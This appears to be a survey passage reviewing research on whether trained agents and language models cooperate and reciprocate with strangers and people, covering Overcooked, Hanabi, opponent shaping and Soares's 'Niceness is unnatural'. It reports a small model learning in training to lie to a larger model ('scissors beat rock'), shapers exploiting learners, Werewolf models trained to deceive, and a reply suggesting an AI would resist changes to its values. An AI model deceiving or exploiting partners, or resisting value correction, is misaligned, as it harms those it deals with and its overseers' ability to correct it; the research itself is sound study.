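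Many simple strategies fall outside this family. One example is to retaliate only after two defections in a row, which requires a longer memory. Another is to cooperate for 50 rounds and then switch to defection. An agent that decides early what kind of partner it has could do badly with either. Testing it with such partners would show whether it had learned a general way to infer how others behave or only how to recognize strategies that depend on the previous round alone.

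Weis and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both observed cooperation only between agents that had trained together. The ten seeds in the more recent study show that the training method repeatedly produces cooperation, but not that an agent from one seed cooperates with an agent from another. Although the prisoner's dilemma leaves little room for incompatible conventions, these agents begin by trying to extort each other, and two agents that do so in different ways could mistake each other for fixed strategies and defect.

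Agents trained with ranked policy memory had met mostly earlier versions of themselves, which differed in skill but had all learned from the same rewards. Melting Pot's designers trained its bots separately and gave them different goals, so the agents' better scores with the bots are stronger evidence of generalization than success with another saved policy would be. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the ability that generalized was profiting from cooperators.

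Reciprocity can also work with a stranger without varied training. The frozen agent of Morri and colleagues did so after training only with itself, because its rule for punishing defection was built in. That rule would also not lead it to defect against an unconditional cooperator.

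## Do agents trained only with other agents cooperate with people?

Agents trained only with other agents can cooperate with people if they share a goal. In the cooking game Overcooked, researchers can now train agents without human data, and people score well with these agents and rate them as good partners. There is much less evidence from social dilemmas. In the social dilemma experiments where trained or learning agents did cooperate with people, the designers had built cooperation into the agents' rewards or strategies, so it did not have to emerge among selfish learners.

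### Overcooked with a person

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made the game a standard test. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, others in a population of agents, and others with a model of human play. They built the model using behavior cloning, which trains a network on recorded games to predict a person's next move. A second model, trained the same way on separate recordings, took the person's place in simulated tests.

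Self-play agents did very well with their own copies and far worse with this stand-in. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a circular corridor, they usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with partners who went the other way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, where an opponent's mistakes help the program. When agents have to cooperate, a teammate's mistakes hurt them, so an agent whose strategy depends on a perfect teammate can do badly with a person.

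Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the other two types, but by a smaller margin than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the clone could not do. A good score with a person may therefore depend a lot on how well the person adapts to the agent.

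### Practice with weaker cooks

Agents can do without the human recordings if their training partners vary enough. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents with different random seeds and saved each one at three stages (untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained). They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent with them. The different seeds gave the new agent partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions gave it less skilled partners.

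Fictitious Co-Play agents cooperated much better when they had trained with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones. Paired with a model that imitates human play, an agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 compared with 1.0. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates human play, and people preferred them as partners.

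Researchers later developed methods to make the training partners' conventions differ more from one another. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the Coordination Ring kitchen with agents trained by one such method, CoMeDi. People scored higher on average with these agents than with an expert human partner, but the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045) and came from only that kitchen.

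### Practice in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents only by self-play and varied the kitchen instead of the partner, using a program that kept generating new kitchens. A smaller game, in which two players must go to opposite goals, illustrates the reasoning. If the game always starts the same way, one player can learn to go up and the other to go down without ever watching each other. When the starting points and goals keep moving, this habit stops working, and each player has to respond to where the other is going.

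Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agents had never seen either kitchen, while the main agents they were compared with had trained in them. People still scored significantly higher with the cross-environment agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents. They scored even higher with E3T, a method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict that partner's moves.

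However, people rated the cross-environment agents as the most adaptive and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. They also rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. Jha and colleagues noticed that their agents tended to get out of a person's way even when this slowed the cooking, which may be why people liked them better but scored lower with them.

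Agents trained in varied kitchens can still develop arbitrary conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several such agents for *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and found that, in the same situation in Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a simple foraging game, agents trained this way handled new locations well but did worse with new partners.

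Combining varied partners with varied kitchens had been difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner actions to their own method, the average score with agents from other training runs fell from about 131 to 28 in the five standard kitchens. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a different combination, Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained a population of agents across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do.

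In their study, 73 people each played one short game with each of six types of agent, in one of the same two kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the 2025 cross-environment method. People also rated its agents the most adaptable, least frustrating and least likely to get in the way.

These agents also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation, an agent held an onion, and the nearer of two pots needed two more onions while the farther pot needed only one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, apparently leaving the farther one for its partner to fill. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walked to the farther pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

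### Partners that take detours

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found another way to vary the training partners without changing the kitchen. They pick a situation that has come up in training, such as a cook standing at a particular spot, and penalize the partner for getting close to it. The penalized situation changes from game to game, so the partner has to find different ways to do the job. The agent gets the ordinary reward and no information about what its partner is avoiding, so it learns to work with many reasonable but imperfect routines.

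In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way scored 168 with agents from other runs of the same method, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play, the next best. In Coordination Ring they scored 316, compared with 175 for cross-environment training. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games with seven types of agent in all five standard kitchens. Their own agents had the highest scores in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for teamwork.

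Neither of these 2026 studies tested the other's method, so it is unclear which method is better. Both used kitchens from 2019 in which each cook can see everything, so neither paired people with agents that use secret codes for hidden recipes, the codes that caused so much trouble in OvercookedV2.

### Do stand-ins for people give the right answer?

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers usually choose and compare agents using clones of human play. In the Overcooked studies by Carroll, Strouse, Zhang, Kang and their colleagues, the agents that did best with clones also did best with people. But Carroll and colleagues found that the size of an agent's lead can differ between clones and people.

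*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger stand-ins for human players in the card game Hanabi. The researchers first trained clones to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from an online community. When paired with themselves, the clones lost all their lives and scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clones' choices. The finished stand-ins almost never scored zero, and their most likely move matched the person's actual move 63% of the time.

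Outside researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the stand-ins but cannot download the stand-ins, which makes it hard to tune an agent to their quirks. The table shows the first two-player scores, out of a maximum of 25.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a clone of 1,858 human games | 19.41 | 20 |
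| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| The clone of 1,858 human games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the stand-ins' own score without using any human data. Other-Play's median score was far above its mean because its games tended to go either well or very badly, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Fictitious Co-Play did poorly, although it had worked well in Overcooked.

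The small clone's result shows that predicting people is different from working with them. Excluding the stand-ins, the clone predicted human moves better than any other agent in the table, yet it had by far the lowest score. The agent trained with that clone predicted human moves very badly but scored 19.41.

Scores also depend on which human-imitating agent stands in for people. Level-4 off-belief agents had scored about four points lower with the one Hu and colleagues used in 2021, perhaps partly because that older imitator easily got into trouble in unfamiliar positions.

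The human games used to build the new stand-ins all came from players who follow a published set of conventions, so a casual player could be a very different partner. No agent had learned to use hints that point to a card other than the one they literally describe. Fukushima and Puphal found that, in the games released with the challenge, such hints came just before only about 2% of plays, so an agent could miss them and still score well. Dizdarević and colleagues note that their stand-ins still need testing with real people.

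Cross-play is a less reliable guide to how well agents will do with people. Jha and colleagues found that cross-environment agents did better than E3T agents in cross-play, averaged over the five standard kitchens, but people scored higher with E3T in the two kitchens they played. In those two kitchens, Kang and colleagues' cross-play scores average about 137 for Fictitious Co-Play, 114 for cross-environment training and 68 for E3T, which reverses the order of the three methods with people in Jha and colleagues' 2025 study. This is not a clean comparison, because the two groups trained their agents differently. For example, E3T got 30 million steps in one study and 3 billion in the other. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to use cross-play rankings to predict results with people.

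In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) say that researchers rarely test this directly. They plan to have 100 people play with four types of agent and compare the results with the agents' cross-play ranking. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters.

In a pilot, 20 people playing alone pressed the side-thruster controls 0.94 times per second, while ordinary trained agents pressed them 6.12 times. Agents with human-like reaction delays and limited perception were much closer to people, at 1.62. These slower agents were also harder to work with. Fictitious Co-Play agents earned 280 on average with unfamiliar partners of the kind they had trained with, but only about 183 with the slower agents.

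### When the person wants something else

Both players in Overcooked and Hanabi receive the same reward. The results so far, including the agents' habit of stepping aside for people, therefore show that the agents can coordinate with people, not that they would give up reward for a person's benefit.

Even in Overcooked, people may want something the game does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, but a person might prefer to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled this plan because all its training partners had pursued the same reward and learned to make onion soup. Those partners differed in conventions and skill, but that variety does not prepare an agent for a person with different goals.

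### Sharing coins with people

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play the Coin Game with trained agents in three experiments. Players help each other in this game by leaving the other's coin, which means passing up a point.

McKee and colleagues used self-play to train selfish agents, which were trained to maximize only their own reward, and prosocial agents, which also had an incentive to keep the two players' rewards equal. The selfish agents never learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their combined reward stayed around zero. The prosocial agents did, though they collected fewer coins. For the tests with people, the researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions.

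In the first experiment, 101 people played three one-minute games with each of the four agents and earned 10 cents per point. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both prosocial agents, even the clumsy one, to both selfish agents. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it was worse at taking their coins.

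People's judgments of the agents' warmth and competence also helped predict which agents they preferred, beyond what their scores predicted. The third experiment tested whether these judgments also predicted what people did. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their score did.

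For the second and third experiments, the researchers raised the rewards by 2 so that nobody could lose points. A player who took the other's coin got 3 points, and the other got none. If the player left it and the other collected it, the player got 2 and the other got 3. As in the original game, leaving a coin that the other player then collected earned the player 1 point less than taking it, and earned the other player 3 more.

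This is the clearest evidence that agents trained only with other agents can be generous to people even when this lowers their own score. But the generosity came from the reward the designers chose, and agents trained only on their own reward did not learn it. The experiments also measured how people judged the agents rather than whether the agents reciprocated. A prosocial agent that spares every partner's coins could make a very good impression and still be easy to exploit.

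### An algorithm that makes deals

Stronger evidence about reciprocity comes from *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), which tested an algorithm with people in repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each game, the algorithm computes a set of possible strategies, some of which propose a particular way of cooperating and punish a partner who departs from it. It then learns during the game which strategy works best with its current partner.

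Without communication, the algorithm did not reliably establish cooperation with people, nor did people with each other. Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange simple prewritten messages, which the algorithm used to propose plans, complain about betrayals and explain punishments. With messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. It also usually did what its messages said it would do, while many of the people broke some of their promises.

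The messages probably helped because punishment alone is ambiguous. A person whose partner defects may not know whether the partner is retaliating, making a mistake or being selfish. With a short message, the agent can explain what went wrong and how to return to cooperation. Most of the reciprocators in earlier sections cannot send messages, so their partners have to infer their intentions from their moves.

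The designers supplied the algorithm's messages and its strategies for rewarding and punishing, and the algorithm learned when to use them with the person it was playing. The result therefore does not show that reciprocity learned in self-play transfers to people. Cooperating also improved the algorithm's own score, so its cooperation is not evidence of concern for the person.

### Why people are difficult partners for reciprocators

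People sometimes defect by accident, and a strict reciprocator handles this badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the worked example's prisoner's dilemma and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. Each then averages (4 − 2)/2 = 1 per round instead of 2. If one of them forgives half of all defections, cooperation usually returns quickly. An agent trained with partners that never defect by accident may not learn to forgive.

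People also care about fairness, which can make them refuse a deal that a reward-maximizer would accept. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played repeatedly with programs that followed either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played with, but less than the generous programs did. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extorter, even though this reduced their own earnings.

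This matters for agents that learn to extort by training with naive learners, as M-FOS did. A learner that maximizes only its own reward accepts the split in the earlier example, 2.5 per round for the extorter and 1 for itself, but a person may give up the 1 to deny the extorter its 2.5. An agent trained only with reward-maximizers would have no experience of a partner that does this.

How people treat a partner also depends on whether they think it is a person or a program. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one or the other. They told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others. The programs were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were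 playing with a program. Participants' bias against programs lasted throughout the game, even when the program kept cooperating.

A person who distrusts machines might begin by defecting. If that person then plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat agent falls into the same cycle of alternating defections that follows an accidental defection, and both average 1 per round. An agent that forgives half of all defections would escape the cycle after an average of two defections by the person. But if the person keeps defecting whatever the agent does, forgiveness only adds to the agent's losses, and the agent would have to tell these two kinds of people apart from their first few moves.

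## Does reciprocity trained into language models reach new partners and new games?

Language models trained to reciprocate in a game have cooperated with new partners who were generous and protected themselves from those who were greedy. The evidence that this reciprocity carries over to other games is much weaker. Nearly all the models trained in these experiments were small, and most date from 2024, several generations behind the best current models.

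### Starting with habits

The small networks in earlier experiments began with random policies. A language model has already learned from human text, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful, so it already has tendencies that affect how it plays its first game. Reinforcement learning on games then strengthens or weakens those tendencies. Researchers have to compare the model's play before and after this reinforcement learning to know what it changed.

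*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma without being trained for it. The models were surprisingly cooperative overall, but they differed a lot. Llama 3 exploited its partners unless they always cooperated, and GPT-4 defected for good after a single defection. Extra information in the prompt could easily change how a model played.

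*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperativeness varies between different developers' models. Anthropic's leading models mostly cooperated even in the final round, when people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. The paper attributes the variation to how each developer trains its models' values. That explanation is plausible, but developers differ in many other ways, so comparing their finished models cannot isolate the effect of values training.

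### Ordinary training makes models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three two-player games. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own reward.

One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not just recall what they had read about it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls, and each could see how much the other valued the items.

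The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, the players privately receive different rock-paper-scissors hands and have ten coins to divide. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message and then demands a number of coins. If the demands total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their demands. Both hands then become public, so a player can find out whether its partner lied.

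The players do best if the one with the losing hand always demands nothing. The other then gets 100, and since each player wins about half the time, both average 50 per round. If both always demand everything, the winner gets 50 and the loser gets 5, an average of 27.5. By cooperating, a player with the losing hand gives up 5 and its partner gains 50. In the worked example, the partner gained only twice what the cooperating player gave up. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, a player benefits from cooperating in Trust-and-Split if its partner's reciprocity is above one tenth.

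Even with such favorable payoffs, ordinary training made every model greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models accurately reported their hands to each other and then demanded all the coins.

Training clearly reduced existing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where every model started above the greedy payoff and then fell to it. The evidence from the other two games is less clear. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, but the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so they may have had little cooperation to lose.

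Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, which made its own coins seem like the valuable ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and demanded less. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

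The smaller model had practiced against the model it exploited, so this result does not show that a greedy model could exploit a stronger one the first time they met. Both OpenAI models were also set to low reasoning effort. In one recorded exchange, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was about arithmetic and did not mention that its partner might be lying.

### Advantage Alignment for language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train models that reciprocate. This opponent-shaping method adds a term for reciprocity to the ordinary learning rule. It suits language models because it changes only the advantages used in ordinary training. LOLA is impractical for networks this large because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

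The method needs a good estimate of each player's advantages. Researchers often train a second network to make this estimate, but that tends to be unstable with language models. Piche and colleagues instead play K complete games from the same starting conditions, with the same hands dealt in each, and calculate

advantage = return in this game − average return in the other K − 1 games

where the return is the discounted reward from the current round onward. Suppose a model earns 50, 40, 30 and 40 in four such games. Its advantage in the first is 50 − (40 + 30 + 40)/3, or about 13. Since the hands were the same in all four, the model does not get credit for a lucky deal. This is the group-relative baseline.

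In half of the training games, the model also played against an earlier version of itself. The table shows average rewards when the researchers removed one component at a time. They used only three training runs for each comparison.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
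| Without the group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the model became greedy in every run, even though it still played with its earlier versions. These earlier versions therefore helped keep cooperation stable in Split No-Comm but could not produce it.

The weight on the term also matters. The term is the product of the two players' advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. If the weight is too large, an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself.

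Training requires both players' rewards, which separate companies might not share, but the trained model needs only what it can observe in the game. Piche and colleagues tested only two-player games. The general formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* handles more players by adding up a term for each of the others, but it multiplies each of their advantages by the same sum of the agent's past advantages. So if one of them behaves badly, the extra term favors harming them all equally.

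### Partners from outside the training

Piche and colleagues tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B models with cooperative and greedy partners. In Split No-Comm, the partners were fixed programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers trained other models as partners, cooperative ones to maximize the players' total reward and greedy ones to maximize their own. The table shows average rewards per round, with the first-named player's reward first.

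| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Greedy agent with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The models protected themselves well against greedy partners, earning almost as much as another greedy agent would have and far more than a cooperator would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with a partner that always cooperated and lost little more than the first round to one that always defected.

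In the other two games, the trained agents earned more on average than their cooperative partners, but those averages include two of the eight training runs in each game that produced greedy agents. If those two runs treated cooperators as a greedy agent does, the other six earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split, compared with about 44 for their partners, and about 131 in Split No-Comm, compared with about 114. The successful runs therefore probably exploited cooperators in Split No-Comm but not in Trust-and-Split.

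The researchers also trained a new selfish model against each frozen Advantage Alignment model. The new model learned to cooperate because its partner punished greed and then returned to cooperation. Morri and colleagues found a similar result with a frozen reciprocator, and in both cases the newcomer adapted to its partner.

Each Advantage Alignment model played only with itself, never with one from another training run. This gap is important because models from different runs might interpret messages differently or disagree about what deserves punishment, as Stastny and colleagues' agents did.

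It is also unclear how many other models the method would work for. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output, though better settings might fix this.

A simpler alternative is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This produced roughly the right behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where the model has to work out what counts as cooperating.

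### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied partners that learn during the interaction. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts Model-Free Opponent Shaping to language models. They used Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from 2024, and had it answer with a single word and no written reasoning.

The partner is an ordinary learner that updates after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so its reward reflects how its play has changed the partner. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, such as how often both players cooperated. An ordinary learner given this kind of summary did not become a shaper.

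In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum of 4, and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated a lot at first, then gradually moved toward constant defection while keeping its partner cooperating. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its partner earned 1.01.

Shaping led to cooperation when cooperation was also best for the shaper. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, but with a shaper both players hunted stag and earned 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. Its partner, whose rewards stayed the same, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86.

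When the shaper was instead rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for it to cooperate while its partner defected. Cooperating with a defector gives a total payoff of 4, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so this reward removes the shaper's reason to retaliate.

To test robustness, the researchers used partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The shapers exploited all of them, earning between 3.95 and 3.99. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of partner and tested it with that partner. The method therefore works from different starting points, but this experiment did not test whether a trained shaper can influence an unfamiliar partner. By the end of training, the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma was defecting almost constantly, which would earn it little more than 1 per round against tit-for-tat.

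### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners and situations. It used Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes but replaced the game worlds with written stories. Players describe their intended actions, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens.

The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub to visit with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. The organizers chose situations in which an agent generally does well only by finding gains for both sides, so exploitation was less rewarding than in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. They also included some uncooperative partners to test whether agents could protect themselves.

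All 25 teams in the contest had to use the same 2024 model, Gemma 2 9B. They could not retrain it and could only write code that managed its memory, instructions and decisions. The contest is therefore evidence about how well designers can guide a model to cooperate with strangers, not about reciprocity learned through reinforcement.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, reports that the average agent scored 0.426 in the final tests, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline agent. Some had moderate success in negotiation, but in general an agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of the following that a situation required: negotiation, persuasion, following conventions, coordination and discouraging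 antisocial behavior.

The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. This weakness is especially relevant to reciprocity, which depends on responding effectively to a partner that defects. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

The rankings changed considerably with the partners. The agent that led after the first round came last of six when the finalists played one another, behind even the baseline agent. The eventual winner had been fourth after the first round. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the public practice situations, which suggests that they had fitted their code to those situations.

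The organizers attributed many failures to the underlying model, which sometimes lost track of its goals or produced irrelevant text. A newer model might avoid these mistakes, so the low scores are weak evidence of what language models can do in late 2026. The 14 held-out situations were also only a small sample of the ways people cooperate.

### Training models to read and persuade

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that reinforcement learning can improve persuasion. In one of their games, Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The study came out in October, but several of the models they trained date from 2024, and the largest had 14 billion parameters.

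Rewarding a model only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, such a model won about 88% of its games at its peak in training but only about 38% at the end. A win depends on many players' decisions, so it is weak evidence of which statements helped. Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models for identifying hidden roles correctly and for getting other players to vote as intended. In nine-player Werewolf, this raised the villagers' win rate from about 10% to at least 95%.

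The trained villagers played 100 games against each of nine other models. Their win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. They also won 94% of their games against Qwen3.7-Max, so the skill was not limited to beating small models.

This is good evidence that the ability to read and influence unfamiliar opponents can carry over, but that ability is not reciprocity. Villagers and wolves have opposite goals, and neither side gains by returning favors. The same trained model also controlled every villager, so it never had to cooperate with a stranger. In a related game, Zhang and colleagues trained models to protect a werewolf by directing votes toward another player, which shows that the same skills can be used to deceive.

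### From one game to another

A language model can play any game that can be described in a prompt, so researchers can test whether it applies what it learned in one game to another. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, again with Gemma 2 2B. They trained the model on the prisoner's dilemma using rewards based on moral principles, with either tit-for-tat or another learning model as its partner.

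Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. As with the shaper, this reward makes cooperating the better choice even with a defector, so the model learns to cooperate unconditionally.

Their deontological (rule-based) reward penalizes the model only for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. How the model treats a defector doesn't affect the reward, so tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation do equally well.

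A third version subtracts this penalty from the model's own payoff. In any single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If the penalty is greater than 1, the model does better in that round by cooperating after its partner cooperates and by defecting after its partner defects. This reward gives the clearest incentive of the three to reciprocate.

Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned these moral strategies even though its prompt asked it to score as many points as possible. Moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy learned in earlier training. Later training on selfish rewards might likewise undo the moral strategies, since ordinary training made Piche and colleagues' models less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

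Some of the strategies carried over to several other games defined by small payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model generalized. The criticism is fair because a model could do well in a similar game by repeating a familiar choice. The effect on reciprocity also depends on which strategy carried over. If a model keeps cooperating in a new game because it learned to maximize total payoff, a defector can exploit it there too.

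In a more demanding test, *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content, but only when it had trained on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits the whole group. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. The complexity of the games also had to match the model's abilities.

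This is evidence against the idea that learning to reciprocate with one partner makes a model behave better in general. One possible reason is that a two-player game rewards attention to one partner's last move, whereas contributing to a group also helps players who may never reciprocate. But harmful actions are not a measure of reciprocity, because a model could learn to reciprocate cooperation in many new games and still do as much harm as before in situations where nobody can reciprocate.

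## Do trained cooperators have a general prosocial disposition?

Agents trained only on their own reward have so far shown little sign of a prosocial disposition, but few experiments have tested them in situations where helping brings no return. The debate therefore relies mostly on arguments about what training should produce and on the fact that people sometimes help strangers they will never meet again.

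### The argument that training selects for detecting who repays

The skeptical argument has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behavior only if it tends to raise the agent's own reward.
2. In a social dilemma, helping a partner raises that reward only if the partner will return the help or would punish a refusal.
3. Training therefore favors policies that help partners who can repay or punish, and that save the cost of helping everyone else.
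4. Such a policy has no reason to spare a partner who can do neither.

The first two steps are hard to dispute when an agent's reward is only its own payoff. They do not apply to McKee and colleagues' prosocial agents, whose reward included equality, and they do not fully apply to Baker's agents, whose reward during training often included a share of their partner's payoff.

The third step holds only if the agent can learn during training which partners it can safely exploit, as Weis and colleagues' agents could. If an agent trained only with reciprocators, the argument shows that nothing in its training protects a helpless partner, but it doesn't show that the agent will exploit one.

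In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares argues more broadly against the hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to care about them much as people care about one another. At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

Soares argues that kindness is only one way to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. It presumably helped them form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or being easy for others to read could do that too. Game-playing agents have used other substitutes for kindness. M-FOS got cooperation from naive learners by extorting them, and the winners of the Melting Pot contest used recognition signals to cooperate with their own side.

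He adds that human kindness depends on many details, such as how far we adopt other people's goals, how patient we are and what kinds of cheating we notice. A very different mind might differ in these details and have something we wouldn't recognize as kindness. Stastny and colleagues' bargaining agents are a small-scale example, since one impartial agent punished another for following a different idea of fairness.

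Soares also suspects that empathy depends on how human brains work. If people use the same mental processes to model themselves and others, imagining someone else's pain could easily be painful. An AI could predict that pain without finding it painful. Understanding a partner's interests is different from caring about them. Morri and colleagues' agent, for example, uses its estimate of its partner's reward both to help the partner and to punish it.

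His last argument is that an AI might lose its kindness when it reflects on its goals. For example, an AI that is kind only to people it can see could resolve this inconsistency by being kind to everyone or by dropping kindness altogether. This hardly matters for a small network with fixed weights that plays the Coin Game, but it could matter for systems that can reason about their goals.

### Replies to Soares

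Several researchers replied in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*. The most detailed reply came from a reviewer of many of the posts on shard theory, which holds that training gives a mind many separate drives, each tied to the situations that reinforced it. The reviewer agreed that kindness will not appear by default and that repeating the evolutionary pressures behind it would be a bad plan, but argued that developers could build mechanisms similar to those in present-day human minds directly, whatever history produced them. If empathy requires modeling others with the same circuits as oneself, developers would need to design the AI to do that. The reviewer also thought that an AI that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid changes that it could foresee would remove that value.

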